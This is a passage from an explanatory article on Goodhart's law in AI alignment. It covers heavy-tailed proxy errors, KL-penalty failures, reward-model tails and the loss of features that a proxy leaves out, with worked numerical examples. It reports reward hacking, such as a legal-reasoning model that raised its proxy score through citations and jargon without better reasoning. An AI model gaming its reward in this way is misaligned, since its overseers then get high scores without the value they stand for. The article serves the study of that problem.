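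If either explanation is right, refusing the small bet shows how people treat losses or how narrowly they think, but little about how much they would value a fortune. A developer who fitted a curve for total wealth to these refusals would wrongly conclude that people get almost nothing from being rich. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) presents a contrasting model, in which the penalty for losses weakens as the stakes grow, so a person refuses the small bet but accepts larger versions of it.

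### Tripling the stakes

Even a curve that fits small bets well can give strange predictions for slightly larger ones. In *Risk Aversion Reversals*, Sung and Wincelberg (2026) describe two imaginary people, Anne and Bob, whose utilities follow the formula above. Anne's ρ is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.3, so Anne is more averse to risk. As in a reward model, the probability of a choice depends on the difference in utility between the options.

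| Choice | Anne picks the sure amount | Bob picks the sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| $8, or an even chance of $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% |
| $24, or an even chance of $12 or $36 | 62% | 65% |
| $14, or an even chance of $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% |
| $42, or an even chance of $18 or $66 | 68% | 77% |

When the stakes triple, the model predicts that Bob will choose more cautiously than Anne. Tripling the stakes multiplies the differences in Bob's utility by 2.2 but the differences in Anne's by only 1.2, because her utility curve bends more. Bob's choices therefore become much more consistent, and since he also prefers the sure amount, he picks it more often.

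Sung and Wincelberg proved that the two most common families of utility curve always produce such reversals for some bets, even if each person has their own pattern of random error. They cite a 2017 experiment in which people did not always reverse. Some other families avoid the problem, so a developer's choice of formula can determine which of two people the model predicts will be more careful with large sums.

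### A good that peaks

The curves so far disagree about how much more a person gains. With a single-peaked good, a curve that fits the ordinary range can be wrong about whether more is better at all. Suppose the true value of an amount *q* is:

V(q) = q − q²/20

Value peaks at 5 when *q* is 10, and falls below zero when *q* is more than 20. Suppose all the data are spread evenly over amounts between 0 and 4. The best-fitting straight line, by least squares, is 0.8*q* + 0.13. In that range, it is never wrong by more than 0.13 and accounts for 99.6% of the variation in true value.

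| Amount | True value | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 16.1 |
| 30 | −15 | 24.1 |

A system that maximised the value predicted by the line would supply as much as it could. If it could supply 30 units, the line would predict a value of about 24, but the true value would be −15, much worse than supplying nothing.

A more flexible curve would help only if the data were good enough. Suppose each measurement of value had a typical random error of 1. A researcher fitting a quadratic would then need about 2,200 measurements between 0 and 4 for an 80% chance of detecting the bend. Even then, a typical 95% confidence interval for the peak would run from about 7 to 29. If the measurements ran from 0 to 8 instead, about 140 would be enough. Doubling the range therefore helps detect the bend as much as taking 16 times as many measurements.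 Using a quadratic also brings back the problem of false peaks.

### Extremal Goodhart

The straight line's failure at 30 units is an example of extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy stops tracking the goal outside the range where the two were correlated. AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant named this effect in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes.

They call one of them model insufficiency. The formula connecting the proxy to the goal is too simple, because there were too few observations or because someone preferred a simpler measure. In their example, the formula leaves out terms that are small in the observed range but grow large outside it. The straight line for the peaked good fails this way because it leaves out the −*q*²/20. If the logarithm is wrong about billionaires because ρ is really 1.26, that is also model insufficiency.

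The other cause is a change in regime, where the formula is correct within the range of the data but a different relationship holds beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which changes with height one way near the ground and another way higher up. The change can also be in the measuring instrument. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, much as a happiness scale can't record anything above its top answer.

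Extreme cases often have unusual causes, which is one reason to expect patterns found in ordinary cases to change at the extremes. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. A pituitary disorder had caused his extreme height. Cases like his are so rare that they hardly weaken the correlation between height and skill, so a strong correlation doesn't show that the relationship holds for the tallest people.

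More data from the ordinary range can reduce model insufficiency, though a lot may be needed, but it can't rule out a change in regime outside that range. For example, choices between smaller sums could not reveal the ceiling on Cramer's curve or the threshold of Bernoulli's prisoner, however many we observed.

### Modelling the uncertainty

A developer can have a system consider many possible curves instead of relying on one. The system would give each curve a probability, then choose the amount with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that a system can safely maximise expected utility if its designers account for everything they know and everything they are unsure of.

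This can work well for the peaked good. Suppose the system can supply up to 30 units and considers only the straight line and the true curve.

| Probability given to the true curve | Amount supplied | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | −15 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 5.0 |

If the system assigns a probability of 90% to the true curve, it does almost as well as it would if it were certain. But it needs a probability of at least 44% to do better than supplying nothing, and data from the ordinary range may not provide that. If the system started at 50% and received 100 measurements between 0 and 4, each with a typical error of 1, its probability for the true curve would usually rise to only about 54%. Its behaviour would depend mostly on the probabilities its designers gave it at the start. If they hadn't thought to include a peaked curve, the system would give it no probability,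 however much data it received.

Uncertainty also has no effect if it is evenly balanced. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers a system whose designers think the proxy is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. The possible errors cancel out on average, so the system maximises the proxy exactly as it would if the proxy were known to be correct. To make the system more careful, the designers have to build in the information that maximising a proxy very hard tends to turn out badly. The research on income and food gives them some reason to expect that the value curve bends downwards more often than upwards, but for most goods nobody has measured how far.

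Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that representing uncertainty in this way does not fully solve the problem. He also withdrew his earlier claim that it solves the simpler case in which a proxy is merely noisy.

Averaging is least helpful where the curves disagree most, because the curve that changes fastest dominates the average. If a system gives equal probability to the logarithm and the curve with ρ = 1.26, going from $1 billion to $2 billion is worth about 0.66 points of happiness, and 93% of that comes from the logarithm. Even if the system gives the logarithm a probability of only 10%, the logarithm accounts for about 60% of the value of that doubling, so the system would keep assigning value to further billions largely because of a curve it rates as unlikely to be right.

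## If true value levels off, does pushing a proxy harder still help?

The straight-line proxy for the peaked good failed because it had the wrong shape. Even a proxy with the right shape contains some noise, so the highest-scoring outcomes tend to have large errors in their favour. Whether pushing such a proxy harder helps or harms depends mainly on how common very large errors are, and on whether they are more common among bad outcomes. This is true even when true value has a ceiling, where only error can raise the score of an outcome that is already as good as it can be.

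### Value plus error

In the simplest model, an outcome's score *U* is its true value *V* plus an error *X*:

U = V + X

A system applies optimization pressure by keeping only outcomes that score above some threshold *t*, and a higher *t* means more pressure. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, 2023) works out how this pressure affects true value if the error is independent of true value, meaning that knowing how good an outcome is doesn't help predict its error.

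Whether pushing a proxy harder still helps depends on how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so extreme errors occur fairly often.

A very high proxy score can come from a fairly large true value plus a fairly large error, or from an extreme amount of just one of them. If both are normally distributed, the combination is more likely, because outcomes in a normal distribution become much rarer with each step away from the average. Fewer than 1% of outcomes that are at least four standard deviations above average are also at least five above. With heavy tails, one extreme amount is more likely than two fairly large ones together, so the highest scores come almost entirely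 from whichever of the two has the heavier tail.

Thomas and Kwa proved that selection eventually achieves nothing, with the average true value of the kept outcomes returning to the average for all outcomes, under three conditions:

- True value has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed. For a very large *x*, two independent errors are twice as likely to add up to more than *x* as one error is to exceed *x* alone.
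- The tail of true value is sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error. For some *p* above 1, *t*^*p* × P(V > t) / P(X > t) shrinks to zero as *t* grows.

They also proved that average true value rises without limit if true value has a finite average and no upper bound, and if P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) shrinks to zero as t grows, where X is the error. The last condition means the error's tail must fall faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's tail does.

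In the bad result that Thomas and Kwa called "catastrophic Goodhart", people end up no worse off than if the system had picked at random, apart from the resources used in the search. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023) includes a short argument that selection can't do worse than random when the error is independent of true value. For any given size of error, an outcome is selected only if its true value is high enough, and throwing out the less valuable outcomes can't lower the average.

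### When value is either 0 or 1

Now suppose true value has a ceiling. Half of all outcomes are worth 0, the other half are worth 1, and nothing is worth more. A valuable outcome needs an error above *t* − 1 to pass, and a worthless one needs an error above *t*. The average true value of the outcomes that pass is therefore:

P(X > t − 1) / [P(X > t − 1) + P(X > t)]

The table below shows the results for three kinds of error. In the last column, the probability that the error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*², for *x* ≥ 1.

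| Outcomes kept | Standard normal error | Exponential error, mean 1 | Error with a 1/*x*² tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score above 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Score above 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Score above 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Score above 10 | over 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Score above 100 | almost 1 | 0.73 | 0.505 |

With normal error, errors above 5 are about 110 times rarer than errors above 4, so almost everything that scores above 5 is valuable. With exponential error, errors become 2.7 times rarer with each extra unit, wherever we start, so raising the threshold makes no difference. With the 1/*x*² tail, errors above 100 are only 2% rarer than errors above 99, and we can infer almost nothing about value from a score above 100.

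True value has the same ceiling in every column, so satiation alone doesn't determine whether more pressure helps. The ceiling does matter when errors are heavy-tailed. Selection would keep working if true value had an even heavier tail than the error, but that is possible only if value is unbounded.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same pattern holds for bounded values in general, if the error is independent and its tail is regular enough. As the proxy is pushed harder, true value approaches its maximum with normally distributed error, reaches a plateau with exponential error, and returns to its average with heavy-tailed error.

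Even when the error has a light tail, though, getting near the maximum true value can take extremely strong selection. If the normal error in the example had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, keeping only the top one in a million outcomes by proxy score would raise average true value from 0.5 to just 0.62.

### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish these possibilities by the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation falls to about zero, so that pushing the score higher is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that pushing the score higher does harm.

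Several cases can be worked out exactly. When true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, average true value levels off at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at 0.58 if it is 1. With power-law error, whose tail falls like 1/*x* raised to some power, true value rises and then falls back to its overall average.

The correlation turns negative because heavy-tailed errors exceed a higher threshold by a larger average margin. With the 1/*x*² tail, errors above any level *x* average 2*x*. Among outcomes that score above 100, the valuable ones had errors above 99, which average 198, so their average score is 199. The worthless ones had errors above 100 and an average score of 200. Choosing the higher scorers from this group would therefore yield a slightly larger share of worthless outcomes than the group as a whole contains.

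A high overall correlation between score and value does little to prevent this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors follow a power law, selecting the top-scoring outcomes can become counterproductive once the share kept falls below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is that correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is 14%. Lowering it to 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) changed the definitions so that they depend more on true value itself. It calls Goodhart's law benign if the correlation among top scorers fades to zero but true value still approaches its maximum, weak if true value stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong only if true value falls to its minimum. The same result can therefore have different names in the two papers.

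| Error in the 0-or-1 example | Average true value as pressure rises | 2024 name | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches 1 | Weak | Benign |
| Exponential | Levels off at 0.73 | Weak | Weak |
| 1/*x*² tail | Rises to 0.8, then returns to 0.5 | Strong | Weak |

### Penalties for straying

AI developers rarely train a language model on the reward score alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model is to produce each output than the original was. Training then aims to maximise:

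average score − β × KL divergence

A smaller β allows more optimization. When an optimum exists, the new model's probability for each output is the original probability times a factor proportional to e^(U/β). In the 0-or-1 example with normal error, average true value is then 1 / (1 + e^(−1/β)), which is 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.993 when β is 0.2. With exponential error of mean 1, the same formula holds as long as β is above 1. As β falls towards 1, the average score grows without limit, but average true value never exceeds 0.73.

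*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the score is heavy-tailed. Some models then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. If true value is light-tailed, a model that close to the original can be at most slightly better.

We can build such a model for the error with a 1/*x*² tail. It behaves exactly like the original 99% of the time and produces an output that scores above 10,000 the other 1% of the time. Its average score rises by about 100 or more, while its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.13. If it instead produces an output that scores above 100 million once in a million times, the average score still rises by at least 100, but the divergence falls to about 0.00002. In both cases, almost all outputs are unchanged, and the rare high-scoring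 ones are no more valuable than average.

This result doesn't require the error to be independent of true value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), Kwa and his co-authors considered the independence assumption the weakest part of the earlier work. The result shows only that bad models with high scores exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and his co-authors thought failure was likely if a developer capped the KL divergence at a fixed level. A model can then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme, while staying under the cap by making them less often or lowering the quality of its other answers.

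They pointed out that a bounded reward would prevent this kind of failure. But if true value is itself heavy-tailed, bounding the reward causes other problems. A stock-trading system with capped rewards, for example, would treat a large loss and a ruinous one the same. Other penalties may work better. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that one alternative keeps scores from growing without limit under a broad class of tails.

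### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues checked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a small OpenAssistant model and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random text, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random text were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

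Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they also used a search algorithm to look for text that Starling would score highly. The best text it found was very improbable and scored only modestly, so using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. That is far less gain for the divergence than in the heavy-tailed example.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text. Leo Gao and colleagues had also reported in 2023 that optimizing hard enough against a reward model eventually made outputs worse, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that errors in real reward models depend on how good the output is.

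### When bad outcomes have bigger errors

In the 0-or-1 example, raising the standard deviation of the errors for worthless outcomes from 1 to 1.5 is enough to produce the decline, even if all the errors are still normal with an average of zero. The proxy might be less reliable for bad outputs because its developers collected fewer judgements of them.

| Outcomes kept | Average true value |
|---|---|
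| All | 0.50 |
| Score above 1 | 0.66 |
| Score above 3 | 0.50 |
| Score above 5 | 0.07 |
| Score above 6 | 0.01 |

Optimizing the proxy hard now does far more harm than choosing at random, so this example is strong Goodhart under both definitions. The harm occurs because nearly all of the highest proxy scores come from the outcomes with the most variable errors. It occurs even though no error is heavy-tailed and the proxy doesn't overrate worthless outcomes on average.

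Gui and colleagues proved in general that if a proxy's errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on true value, selecting harder on the proxy eventually drives true value to whatever level has the most variable errors. In one of their simulations, choosing by the proxy gave the better of two outcomes up to 83% of the time, yet the proxy still failed under heavy selection.

How soon this happens depends on the difference in spread. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, considered a system that generates *n* answers to a problem and returns the one with the highest score. If correct answers have the higher average score but wrong ones have the larger standard deviation, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly:

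n = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

That is about 7 answers if the averages are one unit apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5. It rises to about 3,000 if the larger standard deviation is 1.25, and to about 5 × 10²¹, far more than any system could generate, if it is 1.1. So depending on how much the standard deviations differ, a proxy flaw that is fatal in theory may matter almost immediately or never matter in practice.

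Errors can even be smaller for the best outcomes and still cause trouble. Kwa and colleagues imagined a true value that follows a standard normal distribution, with a normal error of standard deviation 2 for outcomes within one standard deviation of the average, and no error for any others. If every outcome had that error, selection would raise true value without limit. Removing it from the exceptional outcomes means they no longer get lucky scores, and mediocre ones crowd them out. (The paper gives the eventual average as 0, but it should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre outcomes.)

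If true value has no lower limit, pushing a proxy harder can do unlimited harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a case where the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail for worse outcomes. As optimization pressure on the proxy rises, average true value falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi found that if true value and error are jointly normal, and true value varies more than the error, selecting harder on the proxy keeps raising true value whatever the correlation between the two. But in another of their examples, where low-value outcomes tend to have larger errors, selecting harder drives true value to its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail is not always safer when errors depend on value.

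### How often selection goes wrong in practice

Gui and colleagues also looked for declines in real systems, using tasks with checkable answers, where true value is 0 or 1, as in the example. They used public data on mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, with 32 answers to each question from each of four language models. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all were in programming.

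In a separate test with up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy did not clearly decline for any of four reward models when they were given both the question and the answer. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

This evidence is reassuring about moderate optimization pressure, but it can't rule out a decline under stronger pressure. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, one heavy-tailed error still looked harmless when the system chose the best of 512 outcomes, even though true value must eventually return to its average as selection gets stronger. Ordinary tests of reward models can also miss the problem because they average over all outputs, while a system that picks the best of 64 answers takes nearly half its picks from the top 1% of scores.

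### Are real errors anything like noise?

A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that the model leaves out the main reason to worry about Goodhart's law, which is that a proxy may fail outside ordinary conditions. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world full of lifelike dolls. An expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but not one that contains extremely skilled manipulation. The reviewer did not expect such errors to behave like independent noise. The straight line for the peaked good illustrates the objection, since its errors are largest where the true value is worst.

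El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a milder case, in which a recommender system shifts its user's tastes towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy's correlation with true value was 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

Thomas and Kwa had acknowledged in the post that independence is a strong assumption. They expected more complicated plans to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, though some very good plans, such as formal proofs, might be easier to check. They defended independence as a starting point because some features raise a plan's rating by making it better, while others, such as impressive vocabulary or an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan, and the two kinds might be roughly unrelated.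 They also wanted to show that optimization can fail even when errors aren't linked to bad outcomes.

That defence works for their warning about heavy-tailed errors, but not for their reassurance about light-tailed ones. A developer who finds that a proxy has light-tailed errors can't conclude that pushing it harder is safe, because a modest link between error and value can reverse the result.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can write down exactly what people want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or find the point where optimization turns harmful. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default and call for a limit on how hard developers optimize such systems. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the worst case the most likely. For some tasks,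 such as mathematics and programming, developers can check true value directly and look for a decline at the top of the score range. They have no comparable way to check whether a life a thousand times richer than any in the data would be good for the person living it.

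## What happens to the good things a proxy leaves out?

The proxy errors discussed so far are added to true value, often at random, but a proxy can also be wrong because it doesn't measure everything people care about. Economists studied this problem in schools and workplaces long before it came up in AI. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill students in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Similarly, factory workers who are paid by the item may make more items of lower quality or stop looking after the machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when tasks compete for a worker's attention and an employer can measure only some of them, a fixed wage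 can be better than any bonus.

### Why missing features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a similar model for AI systems. A state of the world is a list of features, and people want more of each. Every feature has a lowest possible level, and resources are too limited to have a lot of everything. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the features and rises whenever any of those increases. The system then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as it can.

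Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level there. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little without changing the score, then spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy measures. That would raise the score, so the process could not have finished.

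As Rohin Shah put it in the Alignment Newsletter, the system takes the resources that were supporting the missing features and uses them elsewhere. It doesn't have to be hostile to those features to do this. It will take the resources however much people care about a missing feature, because the proxy doesn't depend on that feature. The same happens when the proxy has diminishing returns, since the system still gains something from the last unit of resources. The proof fails if the proxy has a satiation point that the system can reach without taking resources from the missing features.

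Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell noted that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Whether people lose anything depends on how much they value the extra amounts of the measured features.

### Dividing 100 units between two goods

Suppose a system controls 100 units of resources. Each unit can provide one unit of *x*, which the proxy measures, or one unit of *y*, which it doesn't. People start with 30 units of each, and the other 40 units of resources are idle.

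If true value is √x + √y, both goods have diminishing returns and the starting value is 10.95. The system first spends the idle resources on *x*, which raises *x* to 70 and leaves *y* at 30. True value is then 13.8, close to the 14.1 from the best split, 50 and 50. After that, the system can raise *x* only by taking resources from *y*. It ends with *x* at 100 and *y* at 0, where true value is 10, lower than at the start.

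Most of the damage comes late. When the system has taken 29 of the 30 units of *y*, people are still about as well off as at the start, but losing the last unit leaves them 0.95 worse off.

Other ways of valuing the two goods give very different results. The numbers in this table are comparable only within a row.

| True value | Start: 30 and 30 | 70 and 30 | Proxy maximised: 100 and 0 | Best possible |
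|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| √x + √y | 10.95 | 13.8 | 10 | 14.1 |
| √(xy) | 30 | 45.8 | 0 | 50 |
| min(x, 30) + min(y, 30) | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

In the first row, each unit of *x* makes up exactly for a lost unit of *y*, so leaving *y* out of the proxy does no harm. In the third row, the goods are useful only together, like a holiday home and the time to visit it, so no amount of one can make up for having none of the other. In the last row, both goods have a satiation point at 30. People already have enough of *x*, so more of it doesn't help them, and the system eventually takes away all of *y*.

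How much people lose also depends on how fast returns diminish. If value is *x*^0.9 + *y*^0.9, which is nearly linear, maximising the proxy loses only 7% of the best possible value, compared with 29% for the square roots. The loss also grows with the number of goods the proxy leaves out. With square roots, 100 goods and 100 units of resources, spreading the resources evenly gives a value of 100, while spending everything on one good gives 10.

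Even when true value is a sum, leaving goods out of the proxy can reduce it if each further unit of a good uses more resources than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a recommender system with four features that its designers value equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If no feature can fall below zero, a system that maximises revenue plus engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A proxy with one feature gives a total of 10, and one with three gives 17.3.

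The United Nations' Human Development Index combines scores for life expectancy, schooling and income. Until 2010 the UN averaged the three scores. It now multiplies them and takes the cube root, which *Augmented Human Development* describes as an attempt to make each one count as indispensable. A country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would get 0.70 under the old formula and 0.62 under the new one. But multiplying has the awkward result that the same gain in life expectancy, from the same starting level, adds more to the index of a richer, better-educated country. The value of one good may depend partly on the others, but not in exactly the way a formula assumes.

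### A robot with two squares

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) argued that people fear the effects of Goodhart's law partly because they know that their preferences have diminishing returns, while the models they study usually don't. In his example, a robot can stand on a left square, a right square or the space between them. It earns one point for each turn it spends on the correct square, but it can't find out which square that is. It assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left square and 49.9% to the right.

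The robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever, although it seems wrong that a tiny difference in probability should make the right square irrelevant. Armstrong pointed out that even someone who wanted the robot on the right should accept this policy if they had to decide before learning which square the robot would favour. Over 100 turns, they would have an even chance of getting about 100 points or none. If the robot kept walking back and forth, they would get about 25, because it would spend half its time in the middle. If it changed squares once, halfway through, they would get just under 50. When every point is worth the same, an even chance of 100 is at least as good as either compromise.

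Now suppose that returns diminish, so that after *n* turns on a square, another turn there is worth only 1/(log *n* + 1), and that the experiment has a small chance of ending at each turn. Armstrong showed that the robot should then keep returning to both squares, as long as it gives each a nonzero probability, however small. He compared this with a universe that has twice as much friendship but no fun, which most people would not consider as good as one with both.

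But these returns diminish very slowly, so the robot may take a long time to visit the less likely square. Ignoring the turns it loses by crossing, a robot that is 90% sure of the left square should stay there for about 3,000 turns before trying the right. If it is 99% sure, it should stay for more than 10⁴² turns. If returns fell in proportion to 1/*n*, as on Bernoulli's logarithmic curve, the robot that is 99% sure would wait only about 100 turns. Including diminishing returns in a system's model is therefore not enough if they diminish much more slowly than people's real ones.

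The robot can also compromise when a single option serves both goals. In another version, Armstrong added a square that earns 0.7 points per turn if the left-hand goal is correct and 0.5 if the right-hand one is. Its average is 0.60, higher than the left square's 0.501, so the robot should go there even though returns are linear. In a third version, the goals conflict, and the robot should choose a square that earns 1.5 points under the more likely goal and loses 0.1 under the other. The less likely goal then does worse than if the robot had ignored it.

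Armstrong's argument applies only if the system gives the correct goal some probability. He thought this would be the hardest condition to meet, because designers tend to consider simple goals and what people want is complicated. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the system gives the missing features no weight.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives an example of how much a system could gain by allowing for important features it can't identify. The system has a budget of 1,000, and spending *s* on any feature raises that feature to √s. Five features are known to matter. If the system ignores everything else, it spends 200 on each. But suppose 100 of another 1,000 features also matter, and the system has no information about which ones. To maximise the average of the 105 that matter, it should spend about 67 on each known feature and two-thirds of a unit on each of the others.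 This raises the expected average from 0.67 to 1.17. If people's wellbeing instead depended only on the lowest feature that matters, the system should spend the same amount on all 1,005. Both strategies require a list that includes the features the system might otherwise miss.

### When the result is worse than doing nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a stronger result. If a condition called compactness holds, and at least one missing feature can fall low enough, maximising the proxy eventually pushes true value below any level we choose. The condition concerns all the states that resources allow and that are worth at least some chosen amount, ignoring any lower limits on the features. However low we set that amount, this collection of states must not stretch on forever in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either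 impossible or very bad.

Either diminishing returns or rising costs can be enough to satisfy compactness, if the value people get from spending another unit of resources on a feature shrinks towards zero as the feature grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof of this also assumes that each feature adds to value and to cost independently of the others, which excludes goods that depend on each other for their value.

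Neth argued in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. His example of why it is too weak has two features, *x* and *y*, with a true value of x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy is *x* alone, so the system ends with about 4.25 of *x* and none of *y*. Someone who starts with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25, but someone who starts with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25, because *y* cannot fall below zero. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether people end up worse off than they began.

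The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any value function with a floor. If nothing can be worse than a certain level, then every state that resources allow is at least that good, and the set of those states is unbounded once we ignore the features' own minimums. Yet a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth illustrated this by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The new function ranks every state as before, and the system takes people to the same inferior state, but compactness no longer holds.

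In the example with 100 units, √(xy) and log *x* + log *y* also rank every split that includes some of both goods in the same order. As *y* runs out, the first falls to 0 and the second falls without limit. A ranking therefore can't show whether a split with no *y* is worth nothing or is infinitely bad, but it can show that people would prefer to keep some *y*.

Neth proposed two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best possible state, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its lowest level. A system that maximises the proxy then cannot reach any of the best states. Actual Balance holds if some missing feature is above its lowest level today, and every possible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if the system had done nothing. Both allow value to have a lower limit,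 and neither requires measuring how much better one state is than another.

If value is √x + √y, Minimal Balance always holds. Actual Balance holds if people start with 30 of each good, but not if they start with 20 of each, because the system then raises their value from 8.9 to 10. If value is √(xy), Actual Balance holds whenever people start with some of both goods. If value is x + y, neither condition holds.

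Neth also measures how much value people lose when a proxy is maximised. If value is √x + √y and both *x* and *y* start at 30, maximising the proxy leaves people 4.1 below the best possible value and 0.95 below where they began. Finding a way to measure *y* would be worthwhile if it reduced value by the equivalent of less than 4.1.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since under Actual Balance losing a feature the proxy leaves out would be worse than the present, and the theorem shows that the feature will be lost. But it raises a clear question of whether any achievable amount of what we measure could make up for losing something else entirely. In surveys about the experience machine, people answered a similar question, with pleasure as the measured good, and their answers changed a lot with the details of the story. Actual Balance is plausible for many goods, but such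 surveys can't easily establish it.

We also can't tell from either condition how soon the harm will come. With √x + √y, the harm came only at the last unit of *y*, and a system that stopped slightly earlier would have left people no worse off than at the start.

### Neglect without collapse

In the reviews that NeurIPS published of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer observed that the paper's assumptions about features always being desirable and costly were "doing a lot of work". The paper's model also assumes that the system pursues only the proxy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) relaxes that assumption. In its model, a fraction λ of the system's motivation comes from its evaluation and the rest from what its designers want, so a feature that the evaluation misses gets only 1 − λ of its proper weight.

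We can apply this to the example with 100 units and a true value of √x + √y, if the evaluation weights *x* correctly.

| λ | *x* | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

A system that gives equal weight to its evaluation and its designers' real aims loses only about 5% of the best possible value. Wang and Huang proved that some loss remains whenever the system gives any weight to the evaluation (λ > 0) and the evaluation misses something. They expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 tools make 4,950. They tested neither prediction in an experiment, and not every pair of tools will create a problem that other checks miss.

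Sometimes a feature that the proxy leaves out stays about the same instead of getting worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The theorem predicts a fall only if giving up the missing feature frees something that the proxy can use, and a model can add citations without reasoning any worse. The true reward was also near zero at the start, so there may have been little to lose.

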